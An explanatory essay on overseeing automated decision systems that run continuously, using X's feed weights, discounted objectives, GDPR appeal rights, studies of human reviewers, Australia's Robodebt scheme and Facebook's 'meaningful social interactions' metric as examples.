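# Overseeing automated decision systems that run continuously

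## What a continuously running decision system is made of

A continuously running decision system automatically makes a series of linked decisions with no planned end, rather than one decision on request. Examples include software that orders a social media feed, resets airline fares from hour to hour, or holds a building at a steady temperature. Each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made. Engineers have long run simple systems of this kind in chemical plants and heating, where they can use physics to predict roughly how the process will respond. Machine learning has extended these systems to areas with no such physics, like what people read, watch and buy, and who checks them has also become a question for law and public policy.

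### One day in a feed

The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because X (2026) describes in the notes to its public code what happens each time someone opens the app.

When a reader opens X, the system fetches her recent history (what she liked, answered or shared) and the list of accounts she follows. It collects candidate posts from those accounts and from strangers whose posts resemble ones that have held her interest before. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and posts by accounts she has blocked. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model named Phoenix estimates the probability that she will like it, reply to it, share it, report it, mute its author or take other actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading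 of the code that X released in August 2026, a few thousand candidates enter this process, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares, because a check after the ranking removes posts that X may not show.

Then she reacts, and the system records it. If she refreshes within three minutes, she may get posts from the same scored pool. After that, the system scores posts again, using a history that now includes her reactions from that morning. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reported in January 2026 that Phoenix uses the last 128 posts a user engaged with, and that the average user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed. At that rate, the history goes back at least four days, and further for anyone who scrolls past most posts.

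In the last step, which the user doesn't see, the operator retrains the model on the accumulated records of many users, so the same history will produce somewhat different predictions afterwards. Retraining is slow. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for learning systems, puts the practical limit for large models at about once a day.

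### The parts

The *objective function* is the formula that scores outcomes, and the system tries to make that score as large as possible. In X's feed, the score is essentially the weighted sum of the reader's reactions. The system has to choose posts before the reader reacts, so it uses the probability of each reaction. X added the working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian technology site. The table applies four of these weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

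| Predicted reaction | Weight | Post A: probability → contribution | Post B: probability → contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 → 0.050 | 0.20 → 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 → 0.050 | 0.002 → 0.010 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 → 0.020 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 → −0.023 | 0.0002 → −0.047 |
| **Score** | | **0.097** | **0.073** |

Post B is twice as likely to earn a like and still ranks below Post A. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one particular reader, and that the sum does not count the likes or reports a post has already collected. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes (the weight of 234 on reports divided by 0.5) is therefore a misreading of the formula. Reports are so rare that only a very large weight gives them any influence on the ranking.

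Likes and replies are *proxies*, measurable quantities that the objective uses in place of what people actually want, which here is something like a feed worth reading. Viewing time is another proxy. Elon Musk, who owns X, has described new models meant to predict it better, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* objects that a heated argument can hold a reader as well as a useful explanation can.

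The *decision rule* is the rule or model that turns what the system observes into what it does. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, call it a policy. In X's feed, the decision rule is the whole chain from the first filter to the final sort, including some corrections made outside the weighted sum. For instance, posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score, and an author's second post keeps 62.5 per cent.

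The objective and the decision rule are easy to confuse, and a hypothetical video app in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) helps to separate them. An engineer could write a rule by hand that shows recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. That rule would bore people and never uncover a new interest. Alternatively, the engineer could specify only a reward, such as total watch time, and let an algorithm search for a rule that earns a lot of it. The engineer has then chosen what counts as success without choosing, or necessarily foreseeing, the behaviour that achieves it. Changing the objective can also change behaviour while the predictions stay the same. The paper gives the example of a traffic model that suggests one route when the objective is arrival time and another when it is fuel.

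The system's *data* are the observations it uses to make decisions and the stored records someone may later use to retrain it. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and can change it. X's release shows the division of labour fairly well, since the model learns the probabilities and the company sets the weights. Mick, a commentator who follows the public code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September 2026. Nobody seems to have confirmed those figures independently. Outsiders also see less than the operator does. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying spammers would exploit them.

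An *affected party* is anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it. Readers and authors are affected parties of a feed. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps sent more drivers along a suburban shortcut than it could carry. The congestion affected residents even if they had never used such an app.

### An objective that extends over time

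One post's score is a single number for a single moment. A system that makes linked decisions may have to weigh a gain now against a loss later, and reinforcement learning expresses this as a discounted sum:

R = Σₜ₌₀ᴴ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … (up to step H)

Here t counts the steps, which might be page refreshes or days, starting from zero at the present. The *reward* rₜ is the number the objective assigns to what happened at step t. Σ means "add these up", and H is the *horizon*, the last step that counts. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Each reward is multiplied by γᵗ, which is γ raised to the power t, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. The aim is to find the decision rule with the largest total R on average.

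Small differences in γ matter a good deal. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward ten days away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward today, and one a hundred days away counts for less than 0.003 per cent. With γ at 0.99, the figures are roughly 90 and 37 per cent. When an objective has no last step, γ must be below 1, because otherwise any steady reward adds up to infinity.

Neither a long horizon nor a short one is right in general. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If its horizon is too short, the car may learn to brake hard just before each stop sign, which wears out its brakes and alarms the drivers behind. If its horizon is too long, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead.

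How long a system runs is separate from how far ahead its objective reaches. The notes to X's code list fifteen predicted reactions, from a like to a report, and all are responses to the post in question, so only the r₀ term of the formula remains. Such a system can run for years, and its choices can have effects that build up over years, but the sum it maximises includes none of those later effects.

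### Three kinds of feedback

During the day, the feed ran a fast loop, in which the reader's behaviour shaped her next screen, and a slow loop, in which the records were used to produce a new model. Gilbert and colleagues call the first control feedback and the second behavioural feedback. They add a third kind, exogenous feedback, which passes through the world outside the system.

In *control feedback*, observations change a system's actions but not its decision rule. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. Its actions vary with the weather, but somebody fixed the rule beforehand. Quick control feedback often looks like learning. Facebook users can now type what they want to see more or less of, and Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) promises recommendations that adapt within the same session. An unchanged rule could do that, since the typed request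 is another observation.

In *behavioural feedback*, the system changes its own rule based on experience. A smart thermostat has this second loop if it checks how steady it has kept the room and then adjusts how early it starts the furnace, as a heating engineer once did. Gilbert and colleagues think such systems are unusually hard to govern because users' behaviour helps train them. If someone watches violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer more of them, it is hard to say who is responsible for what that person sees next.

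*Exogenous feedback* occurs when the world around the system changes in response to it. In the white paper's hypothetical example, video makers notice that a recommender favours whatever grabs attention and turn to outrage and conspiracy, which changes the videos the recommender can choose from. A study of nearly 5,000 X users by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues measured effects on readers. As summarised by Nature Asia (2026), it suggests that switching on the "For You" algorithm may move people's political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift persists after they return to a chronological feed. If that is right, the algorithm changed the people whose reactions it then recorded.

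In principle, a designer can make the system account for some of these outside effects by having it observe more and use a longer time horizon. Researchers have tried this with recommenders that consider whether content creators are satisfied enough to stay. But Gilbert and colleagues doubt that anyone can capture all of the surrounding world this way, and they treat exogenous feedback as unavoidable in practice.

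A *feedback loop* is the path by which a system's decisions change the data it later uses to make decisions or the data the operator uses to retrain it. *Drift* is a change over time in the data, the environment or the system's behaviour that makes earlier tests unreliable. Exogenous feedback causes drift, but events unrelated to the system, such as a hard winter or an election, can cause it too.

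### Fixed, retrained, and learning as it runs

People often describe all of these systems as "constantly learning", which blurs three arrangements.

A *fixed model in continuous use* has parameters that the operator sets before release and does not change afterwards, even if the model makes a million decisions a day. It has control feedback but no behavioural feedback, though its decisions may still change the world around it.

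A *periodically retrained model* behaves like a fixed one between updates. For example, users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, could mark a reply as biased or inappropriate, and Meta collected the marks for later versions of the model. Behavioural feedback in such a system passes through the operator, who can review each new version before it goes live.

A system that *learns as it runs* has no such pause. Researchers call the simplest common form a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. For example, an advertising system receives some facts about a visitor, picks an advertisement, records whether the visitor clicks and immediately updates its estimates. It must occasionally pick an advertisement with an uncertain click rate, because otherwise it would never collect the data to estimate that rate. X's public code includes a contextual bandit for trying out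 posts that few people have seen, but it is switched off by default.

A real product may combine all three, so it helps to ask the question about each part separately. For example, X can change how the feed behaves on any day by editing a weight, even if it leaves Phoenix untouched for a month.

A system's effects can keep changing even when all its parts stay fixed. Gilbert and colleagues describe chatbots built on large language models as "technically static" because their parameters do not change as people talk to them, yet their influence on web search and professional writing keeps developing. A system that learned once from stored data cannot pick up an unwelcome new strategy by trial and error after release, and its operator has only one rule and one dataset to document. But it also cannot correct itself as the world moves away from that dataset, so drift becomes the larger worry.

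### Review, oversight and control

*Decision review* means checking one decision about one case. It can be an appeal, a person's approval before the decision takes effect, or an explanation to whoever the decision affects. *System oversight* means checking and correcting a system's objective, data, aggregate effects and changes, throughout its life. X's August 2026 release included information useful for both. A pilot page lets some users look up whether X has labeled their account or posts in a way that may limit their reach, which they can use in decision review. The release also included the weights, which can be used in system oversight because they apply to everyone's feed.

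Overseers will usually want their own metrics. An *oversight metric* is a quantity that overseers track but the designers deliberately leave out of the objective function, such as the difference in performance between demographic groups.

Oversight also differs from direct control, although policy documents often use the words interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, take their distinction partly from research on company boards, where control is the capacity to start, limit or stop an action and oversight is watching over what others do. They treat control as part of operations, exercised before or while the system runs, through means such as programmed limits, a shutdown procedure or a clerk who must approve each payment. Oversight happens at the level of management and policy, or after the event. It includes testing a system for dangerous behaviour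 before release, accident reports, liability for harm and the right to appeal to a human.

This distinction is separate from the one between review and system oversight. Approving a decision in advance is control and hearing an appeal against it is oversight, but both are reviews of a single decision. The classification can also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the control if the system includes her, and an overseer if it includes only the machines. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management but want it written down.

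Oversight meant to prevent harm depends on control. A committee exercises oversight when it reads a feed's quarterly figures and decides that reports should count for more, but the feed stays the same until an engineer changes the weight given to reports.

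## What reviewing individual decisions catches and what it misses

Decision review is much older than automated systems, and most of the legal protection people have against those systems still takes this form. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. Lawyers usually divide the protection into notice, reasons, an appeal and a human decision. With notice and reasons, a person knows there is a decision to question and can see which facts and rule led to it. On appeal, she can produce the payslip or doctor's letter that was missing from her file, and the person hearing the appeal can allow for circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

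Decision review works best when the mistake is a wrong fact about one person who can see it, prove it and gain enough from the correction to make the effort worthwhile. Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefit because its database has merged her record with that of someone with the same name. She knows at once that the record is wrong and can prove it with a birth certificate. The agency might take months to find the error itself, and she needs it corrected even if 99 per cent of the agency's decisions are correct.

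### Rights against a single automated decision

The best-known legal right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

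What a review of individual decisions catches depends heavily on what counts as a "decision". The EU's Court of Justice considered this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. In February 2025, in a case about a phone company that had refused a customer a contract, the Court added that people must get an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied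 to them, and that a complex formula does not meet this requirement.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. These generally allow an organisation to make significant decisions by automated means, as long as it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restriction remains mainly for sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can't avoid the safeguards by having a clerk approve every decision without reading it.

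The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 listed when a significant decision "may be" fully automated, whereas the existing text starts from a right not to be subject to such a decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem to have agreed. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change, and a later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again begins with the individual's right. That draft still allows operators to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

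A joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks on a final text must wait for Parliament to settle its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. For now, the original Article 22 remains law. The exceptions are much the same in every version, so the disagreement is mostly about the starting point and how broadly courts will interpret "necessary".

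These rules rarely apply to a social media feed, because placing one post below another hardly ever has a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a month, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and 5 per cent of the people who get a wrong decision appeal. Assume also that all of those appeals succeed, which favours decision review. The table compares that month with two worse ones.

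| | 1% wrong, 5% appeal | 1.2% wrong, 5% appeal | 1.2% wrong, 4% appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Appeals against them | 500 | 600 | 480 |
| Errors that stand | 9,500 | 11,400 | 11,520 |

When the error rate rises to 1.2 per cent, the system makes 2,000 more errors a month, but only 100 more appeals arrive. If people also become slightly less willing to appeal, perhaps because the form has got longer, the number of appeals falls despite the extra errors.

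In practice the signal is weaker still, because people also appeal against correct decisions. If they appeal against one in a thousand of these, that adds 990 appeals in the first month, for a total of 1,490. In the second month the total is 1,588. The appeals office receives under 7 per cent more appeals, though the system is making 20 per cent more errors. Errors in people's favour produce no appeals.

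The 5 per cent is an assumption, but low appeal rates are common. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that when private Medicare insurers refused to authorise care in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals. The insurers reversed about 82 per cent of those they reconsidered. Both people and software play a part in such refusals, so the figures don't measure automated error, but they show that most people may not appeal even when those who do usually win.

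### Harm without a wrong decision

Appeals can't reveal a harm if no single decision is wrong. Imagine a feed that fills a billion places a day from two equally good sets of posts, one from local newspapers and one from national ones. An equal split would give each set 500 million places, but a slight tilt in the ranking gives the national papers 505 million and the local ones 495 million. Someone who reads 30 posts a day will see about one fewer local post a week. She won't notice, and she couldn't call any particular placement a mistake. Over a year the local papers lose about 1.8 billion views, and their editors may notice the falling traffic but have no individual decision to appeal.

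*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect. It compared people using Twitter's ranked feed with a control group of nearly two million accounts that the company had left on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The difference appeared between parties as groups, but did not carry over reliably to individual politicians. People will disagree about whether this was a harm, but no politician could have discovered it by appealing decisions about her own posts.

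### The argument for looking at the whole system

Legal scholars made a more general argument against relying on appeals long before social media. Its premise is that any organisation that makes very large numbers of decisions will make mistakes, and that its rules, staffing and checks determine how many it makes and who suffers from them. Jerry Mashaw argued this in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the US disability benefits programme, which handled more than a million claims a year. Judges saw few of those claims, so a claimant's chance of a fair result depended much more on the instructions, training and quality checks for the examiners who handled the rest. Under one of the models of justice Mashaw describes, an agency should minimise the combined cost of errors and administration. An elaborate hearing for a few people fails that test if the same money would have prevented more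 errors at the first stage.

The next premise is that automation moves the important choices into general rules, which apply to everyone at once. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules, leading to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. American agencies normally have to invite public comment before they make a general rule, and offer some kind of hearing when they decide a case. Citron pointed out that a programmer who changes policy while writing code can bypass public comment, and that a later hearing does little good if the hearing officer trusts the computer. She wanted a record of the rules applied in each case and training for hearing officers in how computers go wrong, and to catch errors in the rules themselves, she wanted public access to the code and thorough testing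 of it.

The last premise is that an appeal usually corrects a result but leaves its cause in place. Evelyn Douek develops this in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), on how social media companies remove or restrict posts. She thinks lawmakers wrongly treat this work as a kind of court, where the main safeguard is a chance to contest each ruling. A company can have an appeals process that works well and still have bad rules, poor detection software, or staff who bend enforcement to please a government. She would rather regulators required companies to separate rule enforcement from their commercial and lobbying teams, keep records of how they make decisions, and publish plans for managing the risks.

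If these premises hold, someone has to examine the system as a whole. Individual rights are still needed, though, as Margot Kaminski argues in *Binary Governance* (2019). She separates three reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions: to reduce errors and bias, to treat people as individuals, and to make sure that decisions about them rest on acceptable reasons. System oversight is well suited to the first. A woman refused a loan on absurd grounds has a complaint under the other two, even if the lender's overall error rate is very low. Kaminski reads the GDPR as combining individual rights with duties on companies to assess risks across their systems, and she thinks each part is weaker without the other.

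### Can human reviewers correct an algorithm?

Many governments involve people in algorithmic decisions in the hope of gaining the benefits of human judgment. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to reject an algorithm's advice, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green compared the policies with research on how people use such advice and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and sometimes introduce their own bias.

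Green also thought these policies could make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the official who failed to correct it. He proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public could then review the agency's justification before it adopted the algorithm.

He studied policy documents, so his claim about what people can do rests on other researchers' experiments. Several newer experiments support it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) gave hiring and lending tasks to 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025)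 had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice strongly favoured one racial group, participants followed it in up to about 90 per cent of cases. Without such advice, they chose among the groups about equally.

People don't automatically believe what a computer tells them. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert giving the same advice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve results where people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen them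 where the AI was better.

That pattern suggests a reviewer is most useful when she knows something the system doesn't, such as what a claimant has just told her on the phone, and much less useful when she sees only the system's own inputs and score. Manheim and Homewood make the related point that a second reviewer may catch a slip by the first, but further review won't help with a kind of failure that neither understands the system well enough to recognise.

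Most of these experiments used simplified tasks with little at stake for the participants. Review in real workplaces can be better, if an official has years of experience and the authority to disagree, or worse, if she has only four minutes per case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud.

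### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is probably the clearest example of individual appeals failing to stop a faulty rule. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Software compared the two sets of records and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and treated the resulting difference as a debt.

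Suppose, for example, that a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then takes a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system would average her A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefits. It would bill her for A$5,850, even though she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

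The agency had used averaging before automation, but staff had normally checked individual cases. Automation removed much of that checking and raised the number of interventions from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It also left people to disprove debts that the government had never established. When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the number affected at about 450,000. Some of those affected went without food, and two mothers told the court about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

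Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government accepted those rulings but kept raising debts against other people in the same way. Rulings at that level of the tribunal did not bind the agency in other cases, and they were unpublished, so few people who received a notice could have known about them. By not appealing, the government kept the general question from reaching a higher level of the tribunal that published its decisions.

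Much the same thing happened when Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. The agency recalculated what she owed as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Later that year Deanna Amato brought another case, and in November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It had announced a few days earlier that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

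Australia had some system oversight as well as some appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and did not stop it. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The commission also heard that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Overseers who depend on the operator for information can miss a fault that a single well-argued appeal has already exposed.

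Compensation is still under way. The first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, which Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes as similar to the interest people could have earned on money they had repaid. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while individually assessed payments are not due to begin until mid-2028. The payments are to be tax-free, and the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says they will not count as income for people on benefits. Those people must still report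 changes in their bank balances and assets, which Services Australia warns could affect their benefits. Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, a little over a quarter of the estimated number affected. If all of them qualify, the average payment would be A$3,800. Some of the others may not have been eligible, but a remedy that people must apply for seems to have missed many of them, even after a court case was won and notices were sent out.

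### What appeals and system oversight can do for each other

System oversight can improve an average while making results worse for some people. For example, an update to the system with 10,000 errors a month might cut the total to 9,000 but raise errors among 20,000 people with an unusual disability from 200 to 1,200. An overseer who watches only the total would approve the update. She could ask for figures on people with disabilities, but no report can list every combination of circumstances, so people whose combination is missing need a way to object. Robodebt also had an aggregate measure of success, expected savings, which looked better the more debts the system raised.

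Appeals can also reveal faults in the system itself. UA.News' *NRMA Insurance repays 400 injured people after underpayments*, citing an ABC News report, describes an Australian case in which a lawyer noticed that an injured client's weekly payments did not add up. The insurer checked and found that its software had been adjusting certain payments incorrectly since 2019. It repaid about 400 people, who had lost an average of A$940 each. Neither the company nor its regulator had found the fault, although the regulator had censured the same insurer in 2023 for underpaying more than 2,000 others.

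People can use their individual rights to obtain evidence about an automated system even when nobody has contested a particular decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how six Uber drivers used their right to see their personal data to find out how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. The article reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which warns that the Digital Omnibus could make this harder by letting companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as preparing an employment claim. In its May draft, the Council of the EU replaced that ground for refusal with one that requires the company to demonstrate abusive intent. But the draft's explanatory text gives an intention to adversely affect a court case as an example of abuse, so requests like the drivers' could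 still be disputed.

To learn from a successful appeal, an operator needs to record which fact, rule or piece of software caused the error, not just that the appeal was upheld. It then needs to search for other people affected by the same cause. Someone outside the appeals office should also see these records, because the operator may prefer to settle a case quietly. People who appeal are not a representative group, so estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample that includes decisions nobody contested.

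System oversight can also help individuals. If testing shows that a system often misreads self-employed people's income, reviewers should know this before they hear a self-employed person's appeal. When an overseer finds a faulty rule, the operator can correct every decision that used it without waiting for complaints. After Carney's first ruling in 2017, that would have meant finding every other debt based on an average and withdrawing those the agency could not prove another way.

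## How a purpose is turned into an objective function

An objective function is harder to check against the law than the rule behind Robodebt, because few laws specify what a feed or a pricing program should maximise. The operator usually starts with a purpose in ordinary words, such as helping people keep up with their friends, but the software needs a number. Turning the purpose into a number takes a series of choices that mostly look technical, though most are partly judgements about what matters.

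### From a sentence to a score

A town council that pays for a news app to keep residents well informed first has to choose which outcomes would count as success. For instance, residents might know what the council decided last week, or hear about a flood in time to move their cars. Executives or elected officials usually make this choice, often in words vague enough to hide that readers, advertisers and councillors want different things.

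The app can't observe what a resident knows, so data scientists and product managers have to find proxies. They tend to pick from what the software already records, such as whether she opened an article, reached the end or shared it, because surveys cost money and few people answer them. Their choice depends partly on facts, such as whether residents who finish an article about the budget understand the budget. They could test that on a few hundred residents before relying on the proxy.

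The next step is to set the weights, which work like exchange rates between measures. Suppose that of every 100 people who see article A, 30 finish it and one shares it, while 15 finish article B and three share it. If a share counts for ten finished readings, B wins by 45 points to 40. If it counts for five, A wins by 35 to 30. Engineers usually set the weights and adjust them after trials in which some users get the new version and others the old one, so whoever chooses the measure for judging those trials strongly influences the weights. Commercial aims can influence them too. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, describes how Facebook set very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, with a multiplier of up to 600 for live video.

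A hard constraint is a condition that no score can outweigh. The council might allow at most three notifications a day, or require flood warnings to come first however popular other articles are. Lawyers, policy staff and regulators supply most constraints, and someone has to set each threshold. The app then picks the articles with the highest weighted totals among those that satisfy every constraint.

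A safeguard can fail if it is built as a weight when it should be a constraint. Facebook used to halve the score of posts that its software judged harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving was usually enough to keep these posts low in the feed. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which kept them at the top of the feed even after halving.

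### The horizon as a policy choice

The last choice is how far ahead to count gains and losses. Suppose the council's app can send an alarming notification that brings many residents back today, which counts as a gain of 1. Thirty days later, some of them are tired of alarms and switch notifications off, which counts as a loss of 5. With one step per day and a discount factor of γ, the notification scores 1 − 5γ³⁰.

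If γ is 0.9, then γ³⁰ is about 0.042, the later penalty shrinks to 0.21 and the score is about +0.8, so the app sends the notification. If γ is 0.99, then γ³⁰ is about 0.74, the penalty counts as 3.7 and the score is about −2.7, so the app doesn't send it. The decision changes at a γ of about 0.948. Both versions of the app use the same facts about the residents, and only the weight given to next month differs.

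People can make this choice without noticing. If an engineer shortens the step from a day to an hour and leaves γ at 0.99, the cost falls at step 720 and is discounted to almost nothing, so the score rises from −2.7 to nearly +1. A horizon of less than 30 days removes the cost altogether. Engineers often keep a default value for γ, or lower it because distant rewards make learning slower and noisier. These are reasonable technical reasons, but they don't determine how much a council should care about next month. Committees can also choose a horizon openly. The committee behind the US formula for allocating donated lungs did this when it counted survival for one year after a transplant.

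An objective with no discount factor can still have a time horizon, set by the length of the trials used to tune it. If engineers compare two sets of weights in a two-week trial, they won't observe harm that first appears on day 30. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

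### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave his product managers a new goal. Until then they had tried to show users relevant content, and he now wanted them to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, based on internal documents reviewed for the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

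The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and counted it in points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The points were based on the idea that interactions mean more to people when they take more effort, but people also put a lot of effort into arguments, so arguments could score highly too.

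By some measures the change worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and in tests in August 2018 the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. Videos on self-care and animals struggled, while a post about things "almost all white people" say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or quarrelling about race.

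Facebook's researchers heard much the same from politicians. An internal report of April 2019 quoted a Polish party's social media team, which estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians have other reasons to attack each other. Separately, the company's data scientists studied the posts themselves and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

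They proposed removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would travel down long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests had reduced false content. Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further, and according to an employee's memo he would not launch the wider change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was thus using the objective to judge a proposed correction to it. The 2018 surveys could have served as an oversight metric, but their results could not block a launch the way a drop in MSI could.

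Merrill and Oremus used the documents to trace the weight on the "angry" reaction back to 2017, before the MSI change. That year Facebook made each of five new emoji reactions, including "angry", worth five likes, while telling the website Mashable that they counted "a little more than likes".

| Date | Weight of "angry", in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
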